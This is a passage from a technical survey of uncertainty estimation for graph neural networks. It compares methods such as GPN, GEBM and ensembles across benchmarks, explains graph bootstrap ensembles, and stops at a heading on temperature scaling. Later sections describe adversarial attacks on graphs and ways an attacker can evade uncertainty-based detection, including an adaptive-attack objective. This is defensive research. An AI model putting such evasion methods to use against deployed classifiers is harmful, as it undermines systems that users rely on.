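On left-out classes in CoraML, GPN beats energy by 86% to 83% in the transductive test of Stadler and colleagues, but energy beats GPN by 90% to 88% in the inductive test of Fuchsgruber and colleagues. Leakage may explain the reversal, since a GCN that sees papers from the left-out classes during training can learn to label them confidently.

Amazon Photos fits this explanation less well. GPN scores highest there in both studies, and every score is lower in the inductive one. GPN falls from 92% to 87%, the ensemble's disagreement from 89% to 80%, and energy from 80% to 75%.

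The backbone can matter more than the method. Meneghini and colleagues trained ensembles of ten models with three backbones and used disagreement within each ensemble to detect Gaussian noise on Amazon Photos. The AUROC was 59% for GCNs, 68% for APPNP and 99.9% for graph attention networks. Results for plain energy also varied with the backbone. Its AUROC for Gaussian noise on CoraML was 26% with the simple GCN of the GEBM study and 94% with the GCN in *Uncertainty Estimation for Heterophilic Graphs*.

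Tuning also differs between the studies. Fuchsgruber and colleagues gave GPN an entropy weight of 0.0001 and 16 latent dimensions on every graph. The original settings are an entropy weight of 0.001 on CoraML, and 0.00001 with 10 latent dimensions on the Amazon graphs. GPN's CoraML results agree closely between the studies, which suggests that its settings matter little on that graph. Fuchsgruber and colleagues also tried two ways of combining GEBM's energies and kept the one that worked better.

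A training failure can greatly change how a method ranks. Damke and Hüllermeier reported an AUROC of 68% for the attention version of CUQ-GNN on the left-out classes of ogbn-arxiv. When Meneghini and colleagues used the settings Damke and Hüllermeier recommended, the attention and GCN versions reached an accuracy of only 5% to 7%, and the attention version's AUROC was about 40% for every kind of uncertainty. A table that lists only the AUROC would make this training failure look like a weakness of the uncertainty estimate.

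### The mix of shifts in an average

A method's average rank depends on which tests are included. Fuchsgruber and colleagues gave equal weight to left-out classes, structural shifts and feature noise, but the noise tests in their CoraML results can also be averaged separately.

| Mean AUROC on CoraML | Entropy | Plain energy | GEBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three feature-noise tests | 53 | 51 | 86 |
| Four other tests | 80 | 81 | 79 |

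GEBM's lead on this graph comes entirely from its results on feature noise. Bazhenov and colleagues did not test feature noise, so the high rank of entropy in their benchmark does not contradict GEBM's first place. The results are consistent on the one shift that both studies tested, from popular to unpopular nodes, since entropy beats GEBM on that shift in the GEBM study as well.

### Comparisons by inventors and by others

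Most of these comparisons come from papers that introduce one of the methods, and the paper's own method usually wins. GPN had the best epistemic score in all three CoraML tests of its own study. GEBM had the best average rank on all eight datasets, even when Fuchsgruber and colleagues also ranked it against aleatoric scores. But Damke and Hüllermeier's CUQ-GNN did worse than GPN or APPNP on the left-out classes of five of six graphs, and the bootstrap ensembles that Meneghini and colleagues propose detect left-out classes worse than ordinary ensembles do.

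Bazhenov and colleagues published two benchmarks that did not include an uncertainty method of their own. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation for Node Classification* (Bazhenov, Kuznedelev et al., 2023) tested models under feature-based and structural shifts and examined which components of the Dirichlet framework help. Most models lost accuracy under realistic shifts, and their uncertainty estimates no longer matched their errors. Ensembles recovered part of the lost performance. The best single model was NatPN with a GNN encoder.

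In the later benchmark, NatPN ranks well behind softmax entropy on popularity and locality shifts and ahead of it only on density shifts. That benchmark ranks methods only on OOD detection, while the earlier benchmark's conclusion also considers accuracy and how well uncertainty matches errors. The inventors' interest in their own method cannot explain the reversal in NatPN's ranking.

### Choosing which nodes to label

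Fuchsgruber and colleagues tested uncertainty on a different task, active learning, where it is used to choose the next node for a person to label. GPN and energy detected OOD nodes well in other studies, but they did not reliably beat random selection on this task.

The study's theory suggests why. For a classifier that knows how the graph was generated, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(y_{\text{rest}}\mid y_i,y_{\text{known}})}{P(y_{\text{rest}}\mid y_{\text{known}})}=\frac{P(y_i\mid y_{\text{rest}},y_{\text{known}})}{P(y_i\mid y_{\text{known}})}.$$

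Here $y_i$ is the true label of node $i$, $y_{\text{known}}$ the labels already collected, and $y_{\text{rest}}$ the true labels of the remaining nodes. The left side is the factor by which labelling node $i$ raises the probability of the correct labels on the remaining nodes. The right side is the confidence in node $i$'s true class once all other labels are known, divided by the current confidence. This ratio serves as the node's epistemic uncertainty.

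Suppose the classifier assigns a probability of 50% to the true class of each of two papers. Knowing all the other labels would raise that probability to 90% for the first paper and leave it at 50% for the second. Both papers have the same entropy, but labelling the first multiplies the probability of the correct remaining labels by 1.8, while labelling the second leaves it unchanged.

A good detector can rank nodes very differently from the ideal classifier's ratio. An isolated paper with strange text is an obvious outlier, and GPN gave its highest uncertainty to papers in isolated groups. But if no chain of links joins the paper to the rest of the graph, the ideal classifier's ratio for it is 1, because the other labels give no information about it. A real classifier has to learn its weights, so it could still gain something from the paper's words.

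### Aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty as a detector

Meneghini and colleagues measured how well aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty detect the same shifted nodes. Each table cell gives the AUROC on PubMed, with the aleatoric score first.

| Method | Left-out classes | Coin-toss noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-kernel network | 63 / 50 | 68 / 29 | 0 / 100 |
| GPN | 73 / 77 | 59 / 64 | 56 / 64 |
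| GPN, distance penalty on evidence | 77 / 86 | 58 / 62 | 57 / 62 |
| LOP-GPN | 78 / 65 | 45 / 69 | 59 / 77 |
| CUQ-GNN, PageRank | 69 / 64 | 65 / 62 | 94 / 99 |
| CUQ-GNN, attention | 71 / 62 | 59 / 54 | 66 / 68 |
| Ensemble of ten GCNs | 73 / 73 | 70 / 60 | 8 / 38 |

The comparison covered nine Dirichlet models, counting all variants. The epistemic score beat the aleatoric score in three of them on left-out classes, in four on Bernoulli noise and in all nine on Gaussian noise. A plausible explanation is that a paper from a left-out class contains ordinary words and may resemble several known classes at once, which spreads its class probabilities, while Gaussian noise pushes a network's outputs to extremes, so the probabilities look certain.

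So neither score is best for every method and shift. On the full set of eight graphs, the best kind of uncertainty again varied with the model and the shift. In those results, the ordinary ensembles have identical left-out-class scores for two co-authorship graphs in all nine entries, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

### A test on growing graphs

By definition, more data reduces epistemic uncertainty, but a detection test cannot show whether a score falls as training data grows. Meneghini and colleagues therefore trained models on increasingly large samples from the same source and measured whether the models' epistemic uncertainty fell.

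The graph model for this test must be projective, so that a small graph has the same distribution as a piece cut from a larger one. For a set of nodes $A$ inside a larger set $B$, this means

$$\mathbb{P}_A=\mathbb{P}_B\circ\pi_{B\to A}^{-1},$$

where $\pi_{B\to A}$ is the step that deletes everything outside $A$. Consider a model that joins each pair of $n$ nodes with probability $4/n$, so that a node has about four links at any size. A piece of 1,000 nodes cut from a graph of 10,000 has only 0.4 links per node, but a graph generated with 1,000 nodes has four. The model is not projective. If uncertainty changed between the two sizes, the cause could be the change in the process instead of the extra information.

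Meneghini and colleagues used graphons, a family of projective models, in which adding nodes does not change the link probability of an existing pair. Each node has a hidden position $U_i$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In one of their two models, the probability of a link is $e^{-15|U_i-U_j|}$, so nodes 0.1 apart are linked with probability 22% and nodes 0.3 apart with probability 1%. The other model has seven blocks of nodes, with a link probability of about 85% within a block and 2% between blocks. In both models, a node's class depends on its hidden position and is ambiguous where two classes meet.

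They generated graphs of 10,000 nodes and took the first 500, 910, 1,657, 3,017 and 5,493 nodes as the smaller graphs. At each size they trained every model on 5% of the nodes, and they repeated the whole procedure 20 times. A method passes the test, or is consistent, if

- its average epistemic uncertainty never rises, in expectation, as the graph grows, and falls at some point;
- its predicted distribution concentrates on the class probabilities of the ideal classifier as the size tends to infinity.

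### Why Dirichlet methods fail the test

Because GPN's loss counts each label as $1/\lambda$ observations, its best possible prediction for a node with true class probabilities $\eta$ is

$$\text{Dir}\Bigl(1+\frac{1}{\lambda}\eta\Bigr).$$

This formula depends on the setting $\lambda$ but not on the size of the graph. For a node whose true class probabilities are 90% and 10%, the ideal output with $\lambda=0.001$ is $(901,101)$, which gives the more likely class a probability of 90% and has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.0005 nats. With $\lambda=0.1$, the ideal output is $(10,2)$, and these values become 83% and 0.04 nats. The change in $\lambda$ raises the epistemic uncertainty about 80-fold and also shifts the aleatoric uncertainty, although the node and the data are the same.

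CUQ-GNN uses the same loss and has the same problem. LOP-GPN's epistemic uncertainty cannot vanish either, because the method averages Dirichlet distributions that each have this fixed amount of evidence, and disagreement between neighbours can only increase the uncertainty.

The graph-kernel network is a partial exception because its evidence comes from nearby labelled nodes, which become more numerous as a dense graph grows. In theory, its uncertainty can therefore vanish if dropout is off, but its predictions then converge to a weighted average of the nearby labels, which may differ from the ideal classifier's probabilities. With dropout on, as in the original method, the predictions may keep varying even with unlimited data.

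The experiments matched this analysis. The epistemic uncertainty of GPN, LOP-GPN and CUQ-GNN stayed roughly constant from 500 to 10,000 nodes, while that of the graph-kernel network fell but remained substantial. The evidence is weaker for some models because they learned the task poorly. On one of the two kinds of graph, GPN averaged 56% accuracy, and the version with a distance penalty on evidence averaged 16%, close to the 14% expected from guessing among seven classes. But the PageRank version of CUQ-GNN reached 94% on the same graphs, and its uncertainty also stayed roughly constant.

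The values also differ greatly between methods on real graphs. On Coauthor CS, the mean epistemic uncertainty was 0.000004 nats for GPN and 0.53 nats for LOP-GPN.

### Graph bootstrap ensembles

The members of an ordinary ensemble differ only in the random start of training. They are all trained on the same graph, so the ensemble cannot represent the uncertainty from observing only one of the many graphs that the process could have produced. Meneghini and colleagues include this uncertainty by resampling the links. To estimate the probability of a link between nodes $i$ and $j$, they find the 20 nodes most similar to each and average the fraction of $i$'s 20 that link to $j$ and the fraction of $j$'s 20 that link to $i$. If these are 5 of 20 and 3 of 20, the estimate is $(0.25+0.15)/2=0.20$. They then redraw every link from these probabilities and keep the nodes, features and labels.

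A graph bootstrap ensemble trains 100 models, four on each of 25 resampled graphs. Its epistemic uncertainty combines the disagreement between models trained on different graphs with the disagreement between models trained on the same graph from different random starts. The table shows how much the total epistemic uncertainty fell as the graph grew from 500 to 10,000 nodes.

| Backbone | Hidden positions | Seven blocks |
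|---|---|---|
| GCN | 94% | 94% |
| APPNP | 91% | 92% |
| Graph attention | 61% | 34%, less than the 42% at an intermediate size |

Ordinary ensembles of ten models showed no consistent fall with any of the three backbones. Resampling also reduced the disagreement between random starts, which did not shrink in the ordinary ensembles. The ordinary ensembles were also less accurate on the graphs with hidden positions, averaging 81% with APPNP and 73% with graph attention, against 95% and 93% for the bootstrap ensembles. Some of the ordinary ensembles' persistent disagreement may therefore come from unstable training rather than a lack of information.

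Meneghini and colleagues used the true hidden positions to find similar nodes, which gave the bootstrap an advantage it would not have on real data. They also compared its predictions with those of models trained on fresh graphs from the true process, using a distance between 0 and 1. For GCNs on the graphs with hidden positions, the distance was about 0.21 at every size, which they describe as good agreement. A distance of 0.21 is as large as the difference between predictions of 90% and 69% for the same class. The distance did not shrink while the bootstrap's uncertainty fell by 94%, so the bootstrap may be settling on different predictions from the models it should imitate.

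On real graphs, Meneghini and colleagues had to judge similarity by shared neighbours, and the resampled graphs lost much of their structure. Edge homophily in CiteSeer fell from 0.74 to 0.45, and the average clustering coefficient in CoraML fell from 0.29 to 0.06. The table compares disagreement among GCNs in the two kinds of ensemble.

| Graph | Left-out classes: ordinary → bootstrap | Gaussian noise: ordinary → bootstrap |
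|---|---|---|
| CoraML | 81 → 68 | 54 → 98 |
| CiteSeer | 67 → 36 | 58 → 97 |
| PubMed | 73 → 57 | 38 → 78 |
| Amazon Photos | 84 → 50 | 59 → 79 |
| Amazon Computers | 78 → 66 | 76 → 82 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 71 → 63 | 68 → 56 |

Bootstrapping worsened detection of left-out classes on all six graphs but improved detection of extreme noise on five. It also lowered accuracy on CoraML from 82% to 69%. The method is slow, since generating the 25 graphs for ogbn-arxiv took 2.3 hours before any training.

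Meneghini and colleagues call the bootstrap ensemble a candidate and have not proved that it is consistent. They also test it only on dense graphons, where the number of links per node grows with the graph. At 10,000 nodes, the average node has more than 1,200 links, compared with between four and five in the PubMed citation graph.

### Whether a detector has to measure epistemic uncertainty

If GPN or GEBM is used only to find shifted nodes, its score does not have to pass the growth test. AUROC depends on how the score orders nodes within one graph, while the growth test concerns the score's average level across graphs of different sizes. A score of $1/n$ for every node would shrink to zero as the graph grows but would detect nothing. Multiplying all of GPN's pseudo-counts by 1,000 would leave its ranking of nodes by total evidence almost unchanged.

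The reply does not cover uses that depend on the size of the score. An operator who sets an alarm threshold on one model cannot reuse it on a model with a different $\lambda$. A low GPN score also does not show that more labels would not help, since the score would be about as low with a twentieth of the data. The active-learning results support this, because choosing a node to label requires knowing what the label would add, and good detectors did no better than chance at choosing nodes.

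A growth test on real data would show whether the distinction matters in practice. Meneghini and colleagues propose building benchmarks from graphs with a known growth process. Citation graphs with publication dates are an obvious source, but their topics and vocabulary change over time, so retraining a model each year would change both the amount of data and the process that generated it.

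## Whether uncertainty rises when the graph is attacked

Left-out classes, feature noise and new publication dates change a graph independently of the model that labels it. An attacker, by contrast, chooses the changes that do the most damage and can make the result resemble ordinary data. A good epistemic uncertainty score should be higher at attacked nodes, but few studies have measured whether it is, because most research on attacked graphs reports only accuracy.

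### What an attacker can change

An attacker can change a graph's links or features, but most defences address only links. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) tested seven well-known defences, and only one of the papers that proposed them also discusses changed features.

A poisoning attack changes the graph before training, and an evasion attack changes it afterwards. Suppose the attacker may add or delete $\Delta$ links in total, turning the adjacency matrix $A$ into $\tilde A$. A poisoning attack solves

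$$\max_{\tilde A}\ \ell_{\text{attack}}\bigl(f_{\theta(\tilde A)}(\tilde A,X),\,y\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\tilde A-A\|_0\le 2\Delta,$$

where $f$ is the GNN, $\theta(\tilde A)$ are the weights it learns from the changed graph, and $\ell_{\text{attack}}$ is a loss that grows as the predictions get worse. The expression $\|\tilde A-A\|_0$ counts the changed entries, and each link appears twice in the matrix. In an evasion attack, the weights stay fixed at $\theta(A)$. Poisoning fits the transductive setting, and evasion fits the inductive one.

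A local attack tries to change the label of one node, and a global attack tries to lower accuracy on the whole test set. Researchers usually set a local budget relative to the target's number of links, so a budget of 70% allows seven changes at a node with ten neighbours. Global budgets are shares of all links in the graph, so 5% on Cora is about 271 links.

*Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) limits feature changes both per node and in total. In a citation graph with a limit of 5 words per paper and 12 in total, an attacker could change five words in each of two papers and two words in a third. None of these has to be the paper the attacker wants misclassified, because message passing carries the features of nearby papers to it.

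Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the model, its weights and the data. Others know only the graph and some labels, and train their own stand-in model to choose which changes to make. The table lists the common attacks on links.

| Attack | How it chooses the changes |
|---|---|
| Random | Adds links between randomly chosen nodes |
| DICE | Deletes links within a class and adds links between classes, at random |
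| FGA | Changes the links that have the strongest gradient of the loss, usually around one target |
| Nettack | Picks the most damaging change for one target, step by step |
| Metattack | Treats the links as parameters and follows the gradient through the training process |
| PGD | Lets links take values between 0 and 1, follows the gradient, then samples a real graph |

### Edge changes leave GPN's epistemic uncertainty constant

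Stadler and colleagues perturbed graphs by moving links at random and by applying DICE, each on up to 99% of the links. Aleatoric uncertainty rose for every model, but GPN's average epistemic uncertainty stayed constant, so it did not reveal the changes even when they affected almost every link.

A graph in which 800 of 1,000 links join nodes of the same class has an edge homophily of 0.80. A DICE attack that deletes 100 of those 800 links and adds 100 links between classes lowers it to 0.70. With 495 deletions and 495 additions, it falls to about 0.31.

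The constant average follows from how GPN spreads its evidence. Averaged over all $n$ nodes, the total evidence after spreading is

$$\frac1n\sum_i\beta^{\text{agg}}_{i0}=\sum_j w_j\,\beta^{\text{ft}}_{j0},\qquad w_j=\frac1n\sum_i\Pi_{ij}.$$

If the weights $\Pi_{ij}$ that each node gives to the others sum to one, the $w_j$ also sum to one, whatever the links are. In a trained model, the feature evidence $\beta^{\text{ft}}$ does not depend on the links. Changing links therefore moves the average only if it gives more weight to nodes with unusually high or low evidence. The GCN weights that Stadler and colleagues used sum only approximately to one, so the same reasoning holds roughly.

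An average over all nodes could still hide a rise in uncertainty at the attacked ones. The following example shows why GPN need not produce such a rise. The target and its two neighbours each have 8 pseudo-counts for class A, and the target gives weight 0.2 to itself and 0.4 to each neighbour. The attacker replaces neighbours with nodes that have either 8 pseudo-counts for class B or no evidence.

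| Neighbours after the attack | Posterior | Probability of A | Total evidence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A (no attack) | (9, 1) | 90% | 10 | 0.33 |
| A and B | (5.8, 4.2) | 58% | 10 | 0.68 |
| B and B | (2.6, 7.4) | 26% | 10 | 0.57 |
| A and a node without evidence | (5.8, 1) | 85% | 6.8 | 0.42 |

Linking the target node to familiar nodes of class B flips its label without changing the total evidence, so GPN's epistemic uncertainty stays the same. The uncertainty does rise when the new neighbour has no evidence, but such a neighbour cannot change the label.

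The aleatoric score does better, but the attacker can limit its rise. Entropy is highest when the neighbours are split between classes, and it falls once the false neighbours dominate. Random rewiring and DICE scatter the false neighbours over many classes, so they tend to raise entropy more than an attack that adds links to only one class.

Stadler and colleagues consider the constant average reasonable. LOP-GPN and GEBM are better candidates for flagging an attacked node because they let conflict between neighbours raise epistemic uncertainty. However, their published tests cover noise, left-out classes and naturally occurring conflict, not attacks. The same limit would apply to both, since conflict shrinks when false neighbours outnumber real ones.

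### Defences that give uncertain nodes less influence

Some researchers use uncertainty inside the model, as a way to weaken the influence of attacked nodes, rather than as a warning to the user. In 2019, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Robust Graph Convolutional Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, proposed RGCN, which represents each node by normal distributions with means $\mu_j$ and variances $\sigma_j$ instead of by fixed numbers. When a node combines its neighbours, each neighbour's usual GCN weight is multiplied by

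$$\alpha_j=e^{-\gamma\sigma_j}.$$

With $\gamma=1$, a neighbour with variance 0.1 keeps 90% of its weight, and one with variance 2 keeps 14%. Zhu and colleagues expect attacked nodes to have large variances and therefore pass on less of the damage.

The formulas do not ensure this. In the first layer, a node's variance comes only from its own features. In later layers, it comes from the sum

$$\sum_j\frac{\sigma_j\,\alpha_j^2}{\tilde d_i\,\tilde d_j},$$

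where $\tilde d_i$ is the number of neighbours of node $i$, counting itself. The sum contains the neighbours' variances but not their means. Two neighbours with means of 3 and −3 produce the same variance as two neighbours that both have a mean of 3. A false link between ordinary papers from different fields creates a conflict in the means, which is exactly what the variance omits.

*Uncertainty-aware Attention Graph Neural Network for Defending Adversarial Attacks* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduces UAG, a defence that takes such conflict into account. UAG estimates two uncertainties for each node, one from the variance of its predictions under Monte Carlo dropout and the other from a learned estimate of how many different classes occur among the nodes up to two links away. More uncertain nodes get lower weights, and each link gets the lower weight of the two nodes it connects.

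Feng and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as the number of classes around a node grew, both on the clean graph and after DICE or Metattack had changed 20% of the links. Accuracy also fell as either of the two uncertainty estimates rose. This supports using the estimates to find errors, but the number of classes is a weak signal of a concentrated attack. Six false links add only one class to a neighbourhood if they all go to the same wrong class, but six if each goes to a different one. In the seven-class example of a node with four neighbours, only the links to a single class changed the node's label.

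UM-GNN, the model in *Uncertainty-Matching Graph Neural Networks to Defend Against Poisoning Attacks*, trains two networks together. The first is a GCN, which uses the links, and the second uses only the features and learns to match the GCN's predictions at all nodes. After training, only the second network makes predictions, so later changes to the links cannot affect them.

The design aims to give less influence to nodes where the GCN is uncertain. With $U_i$ for the entropy of the GCN's average prediction under dropout, the paper defines the weight of node $i$ as

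$$\beta_i=\frac{e^{-\alpha_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\alpha_j}},\qquad \alpha_i=\ln\frac{1}{1+U_i}.$$

As printed, the formula makes $\beta_i$ proportional to $1+U_i$, so uncertain nodes receive more weight. Two nodes with entropies of 0.1 and 1.9 get 28% and 72% of their combined weight. Removing the minus signs reverses these shares, which matches the paper's description, so the printed formula probably contains an error. Even without the minus signs, the most uncertain node possible with seven classes keeps about a third of the weight of a certain one. If the attack makes the model confidently misclassify a node, that node keeps nearly its full weight.

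The strongest results for UM-GNN are against FGA. The experiment used 100 target nodes that an ordinary GCN classified correctly. At each target, the attack could make as many changes as the target had links. The table shows the share of targets that each model misclassified after training on the poisoned graph.

| Model | Cora | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 78% | 73% |
| Graph attention network | 71% | 74% |
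| RGCN | 73% | 76% |
| UM-GNN | 21% | 23% |

RGCN was slightly better than the undefended GCN on Cora and slightly worse on CiteSeer. UM-GNN's advantage was smaller against global attacks, at 3 to 5 points of accuracy for Metattack and 1 to 2 points for PGD. Against DICE on CiteSeer, the advantage reached about 15 points when the attack made as many changes as there were original links.

These figures do not show how much the uncertainty weights contributed. The comparison includes neither a network trained on features alone nor a version of UM-GNN with equal weights, so the gain may come mostly from making predictions without links. The experiments measure accuracy and do not test whether the GCN's entropy was higher at the 100 targets than at other nodes.

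### Attacks on the uncertainty estimate itself

An attacker can also target the uncertainty score. Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, tested this for four Dirichlet models on two image datasets and two tabular datasets. One of the models was PostNet, a method for independent inputs that Stadler and colleagues developed into GPN. The other three, PriorNet, DDNet and EvNet, predict the Dirichlet parameters without estimating densities.

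They used two kinds of attack that each change an input by at most a set distance, the radius. A label attack raises the classification loss without targeting uncertainty. An uncertainty attack changes the entropy of the predicted Dirichlet distribution to make familiar inputs look unfamiliar, or unfamiliar inputs look familiar.

The table gives results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, with photographs of house numbers as the OOD data. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve. In the OOD columns, the uncertainty attack changes only the CIFAR-10 images. In the last two columns, the task is to distinguish images under a label attack from clean ones.

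| Model | OOD, no attack | OOD, radius 0.1 | OOD, radius 0.5 | Label attack, radius 0.1 | Label attack, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 81.8 | 64.3 | 22.4 | 63.4 | 42.1 |
| PriorNet | 54.4 | 40.1 | 17.9 | 53.3 | 55.6 |
| DDNet | 82.8 | 71.4 | 28.9 | 55.8 | 57.3 |
| EvNet | 80.3 | 62.4 | 21.7 | 48.4 | 46.3 |

The uncertainty attack removed almost all of the models' ability to detect OOD images. At a radius of 0.5, three of the four models already scored below guessing, which scores about 28%. At larger radii, several models settled at 15.4%, the lowest score possible given that baseline.

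The label attacks were hard to detect even though they did not target uncertainty. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, guessing scores 50% and the lowest possible detection score is 31%. PostNet fell to 31.2% at a radius of 4, so it was more certain about almost every attacked image than about the clean ones.

On a tabular dataset of motor measurements, PostNet scored 37% at detecting label attacks with a radius of 0.5 and 99% at a radius of 4. Density estimates are low far from the data, so they catch large changes but miss small ones. GPN's theorem about features has the same limitation.

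Kopetzki and colleagues then trained the models on attacked or noisy examples, which made them more robust on familiar data or on OOD data, but not on both. They also argue that if an attack changes an image too little to alter its meaning, the model should keep the right answer and its confidence rather than become more uncertain. The argument is weaker for graphs, because a genuine citation to a paper from another field is informative, and the link alone does not show whether it is forged.

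Researchers do not appear to have repeated these experiments on Dirichlet models for graphs. The most similar attacks on graphs either change a GNN's softmax confidence without changing its predicted label or reduce the coverage of prediction sets, as the evolutionary attack EvA does.

An uncertainty attack on GPN would not need gradients, because links to familiar nodes add to a node's total evidence. For example, a two-class model might weight a node's own evidence by 0.2 and split the remaining 0.8 equally among its neighbours. If an unfamiliar node and its two neighbours have no evidence, the node's total is 2, which comes entirely from the prior. If the attacker links it to two familiar nodes with 8 pseudo-counts each, the total rises to 5.2, and the node looks more familiar although its features are unchanged.

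### Why a defence must face attacks designed for it

Most studies of defences choose the harmful links by attacking an ordinary GCN and then give the changed graph to the defended model. The attacks on UM-GNN worked this way. Such a test shows only that the defence blocks changes chosen without knowledge of it. An adaptive attack uses full knowledge of the defence.

Before running any experiments, Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories and chose seven to attack, usually the most cited in each category. The seven included RGCN but not UAG, another of the 49. On CoraML and CiteSeer, global attacks could change up to 15% of all links, and local attacks could change up to twice as many links as the target had.

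Mujkanovic and colleagues found that robustness was on average 40% lower under adaptive attacks than under the usual ones. They measured robustness as the area under the curve of accuracy against attack budget. For global attacks, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores the links, because below that level a defender would do better to discard the graph. Almost half of the defences did worse under global attacks than an ordinary GCN whose settings the researchers had also tuned, and most of the others made no meaningful difference.

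SVD-GCN did worst. It replaces the adjacency matrix with an approximation that keeps only its main patterns, which removes the links that ordinary attacks add. Mujkanovic and colleagues approximated this step with a function that has useful gradients, which let them find links that the step keeps, many of them to nodes with many neighbours. Accuracy fell to 24% in one setting and 9% in another. A first version of this attack took three days to build, and a first version of the attack on a defence that deletes links between dissimilar nodes took half an hour.

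Defences often add a term to the training loss or filter links by some property, and Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that an attacker can include the same term or avoid the links that the filter catches. Attackers can adapt to defences that use uncertainty in the same way. Against RGCN, they can choose false neighbours with low variance, and against UM-GNN, they can look for links that make the GCN confident in the wrong class.

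*Feature-Context Consistency* (October 2026) tests a detector that scores how well a node's features fit its surroundings. When the attacker followed the detector's own gradients, the AUROC for finding adversarial nodes on the XBlock dataset fell from 90% at the smallest attack budget to 66% at the largest. On Reddit, it fell to 7%, so the attacked nodes looked more normal than the clean ones.

A proof of robustness covers every attack within a given budget, so new attacks within that budget cannot invalidate it. Zügner and Günnemann compute a lower bound $m_c$ on the gap between the score of a node's class and that of every other class $c$, over all changes to the features within the budget. If every bound is positive, no such attack can change the label. In their experiments, training with these bounds guaranteed up to four times as many nodes. The bounds also imply that the softmax confidence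 cannot fall below $1/(1+\sum_c e^{-m_c})$, which is 55% with seven classes and every $m_c$ equal to 2.

*Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) uses randomised smoothing to protect against changes to links. The method randomly adds or removes the link between each pair of nodes with a small probability, runs the GNN many times and outputs the most common label. If that label wins by a wide enough margin, no attack that changes up to $K$ links can alter it. On Cora, the smoothed GCN's label was both correct and guaranteed not to change for 55% of the test nodes with up to 5 changed links, 50% with up to 10 and 49% with up to 15.

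These guarantees cover the label and do not ensure that a node without a guarantee gets a high uncertainty score when an attack succeeds. However, the theorem of Wang and colleagues holds for any classifier with binary inputs, including one that only decides whether a node's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Kopetzki and colleagues used smoothing this way to certify the decision between ID and OOD images, so the same could be done for a graph.

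### The missing experiment

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how well a GNN's own uncertainty estimates separate attacked nodes from clean ones, or wrong predictions from correct ones, under attacks designed to evade those estimates. *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025), for example, applies Metattack and PGD to three graphs but evaluates only node classification.

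Existing tools are enough to run such a test. A local attack suits it best because the attacked nodes are known. The experimenter would record every uncertainty score for each target before and after the attack, as Stadler and colleagues did for noisy features, and then compute two AUROCs. The first would measure how well a score separates attacked targets from clean nodes. The second would measure how well it separates targets whose predicted label changed from those that kept the right label, since only the changed labels harm the user.

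Each method should face three attackers with the same budget. A random attacker provides the control, because adding links alone changes a GCN's confidence. A second would attack the label without regard to uncertainty. An adaptive attacker would solve

$$\max_{\tilde A}\ \Bigl(\max_{c\neq t}z_c-z_t\Bigr)-\lambda\,u(\tilde A),$$

where $z_t$ is the score of the target's true class, $u$ is the uncertainty score and $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about staying hidden. At $\lambda=0$, this is an ordinary label attack. Raising $\lambda$ would show how many more links the attacker needs in order to change the label without raising an alarm, which is a more useful figure than a single AUROC.

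The comparison should include GPN's two scores, LOP-GPN, GEBM and an ensemble. False links cannot change GPN's features-only score, and its neighbour-aware score should stay nearly flat if the attacker uses familiar nodes. Scores that treat conflict between neighbours as epistemic uncertainty should rise at small attack budgets and fall back once the false neighbours dominate. Testing on a heterophilic graph as well would show whether these scores can distinguish an attack from ordinary disagreement between neighbours.

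## Calibration of confidence, and attacks that undo it

An uncertainty score can detect unusual or attacked nodes if it only ranks them as more uncertain than normal nodes. But a user who acts automatically on every label predicted with at least 90% confidence also needs at least about 90% of those labels to be right. Several methods correct a GNN's confidence after training, but an attacker can undo the correction by changing a few links, without changing any predicted label.

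### Confidence that is too low or too high

Teixeira, Jalaian and Ribeiro (2019) found in *Are Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?* that a GNN's calibration depends strongly on the dataset. On PubMed, the ECE of a GCN, a graph attention network and GIN was between 0.04 and 0.05. On CiteSeer, it was 0.24 for the GCN and 0.30 for the attention network, but only 0.06 for GIN, the least accurate of the three.

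Later work found that graph neural networks tend to be underconfident. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Be Confident! Towards Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks via Confidence Calibration*, trained GCNs and attention networks on four citation graphs and sorted the test nodes into 20 bins by confidence. Accuracy was higher than confidence in most bins. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?*, saw the same tendency on six of seven graphs and good calibration on the seventh, Coauthor Physics. An image classifier that they trained for comparison was overconfident.

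Averaging over neighbours is a plausible cause of the underconfidence, and Bahi's artificial graph shows how it could work. If each node has ten neighbours, 90% of them in its own class, and $r=\sigma=1$, the averaged feature $g$ is centred at $+0.8$ for one class and $-0.8$ for the other, with a variance of 0.136. By Bayes' rule, the correct logit is $(2\times0.8/0.136)\,g\approx11.8g$. A node with $g=0.3$ has a 97% probability of belonging to the positive class, but a classifier needs a weight of 11.8 to output that figure. Training usually penalises large weights, which pulls them towards zero. A classifier with a weight of 4 gives the node a confidence of 77%.

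A model that is underconfident on familiar nodes can be overconfident on unfamiliar ones, where the same weight can be much too large. Suppose the noise variance of the features rises from 1 to 25 after training. The correct weight falls to 0.63 because the averaged feature is now mostly noise. For a node with $g=1.6$, a typical value under this noise, the weight of 4 gives a confidence of 99.8%, but the correct probability is 73%.

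Bahi describes both cases with one number, the calibration slope $\kappa$. For two classes, a prediction with logit $t$ has confidence $s(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ and is right with probability $s(\kappa t)$. The model is underconfident if $\kappa$ is above 1 and overconfident if it is below 1. In the example, $\kappa$ is the correct weight divided by the model's weight, which is 2.9 on familiar nodes and 0.16 under the noise.

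### Temperature scaling

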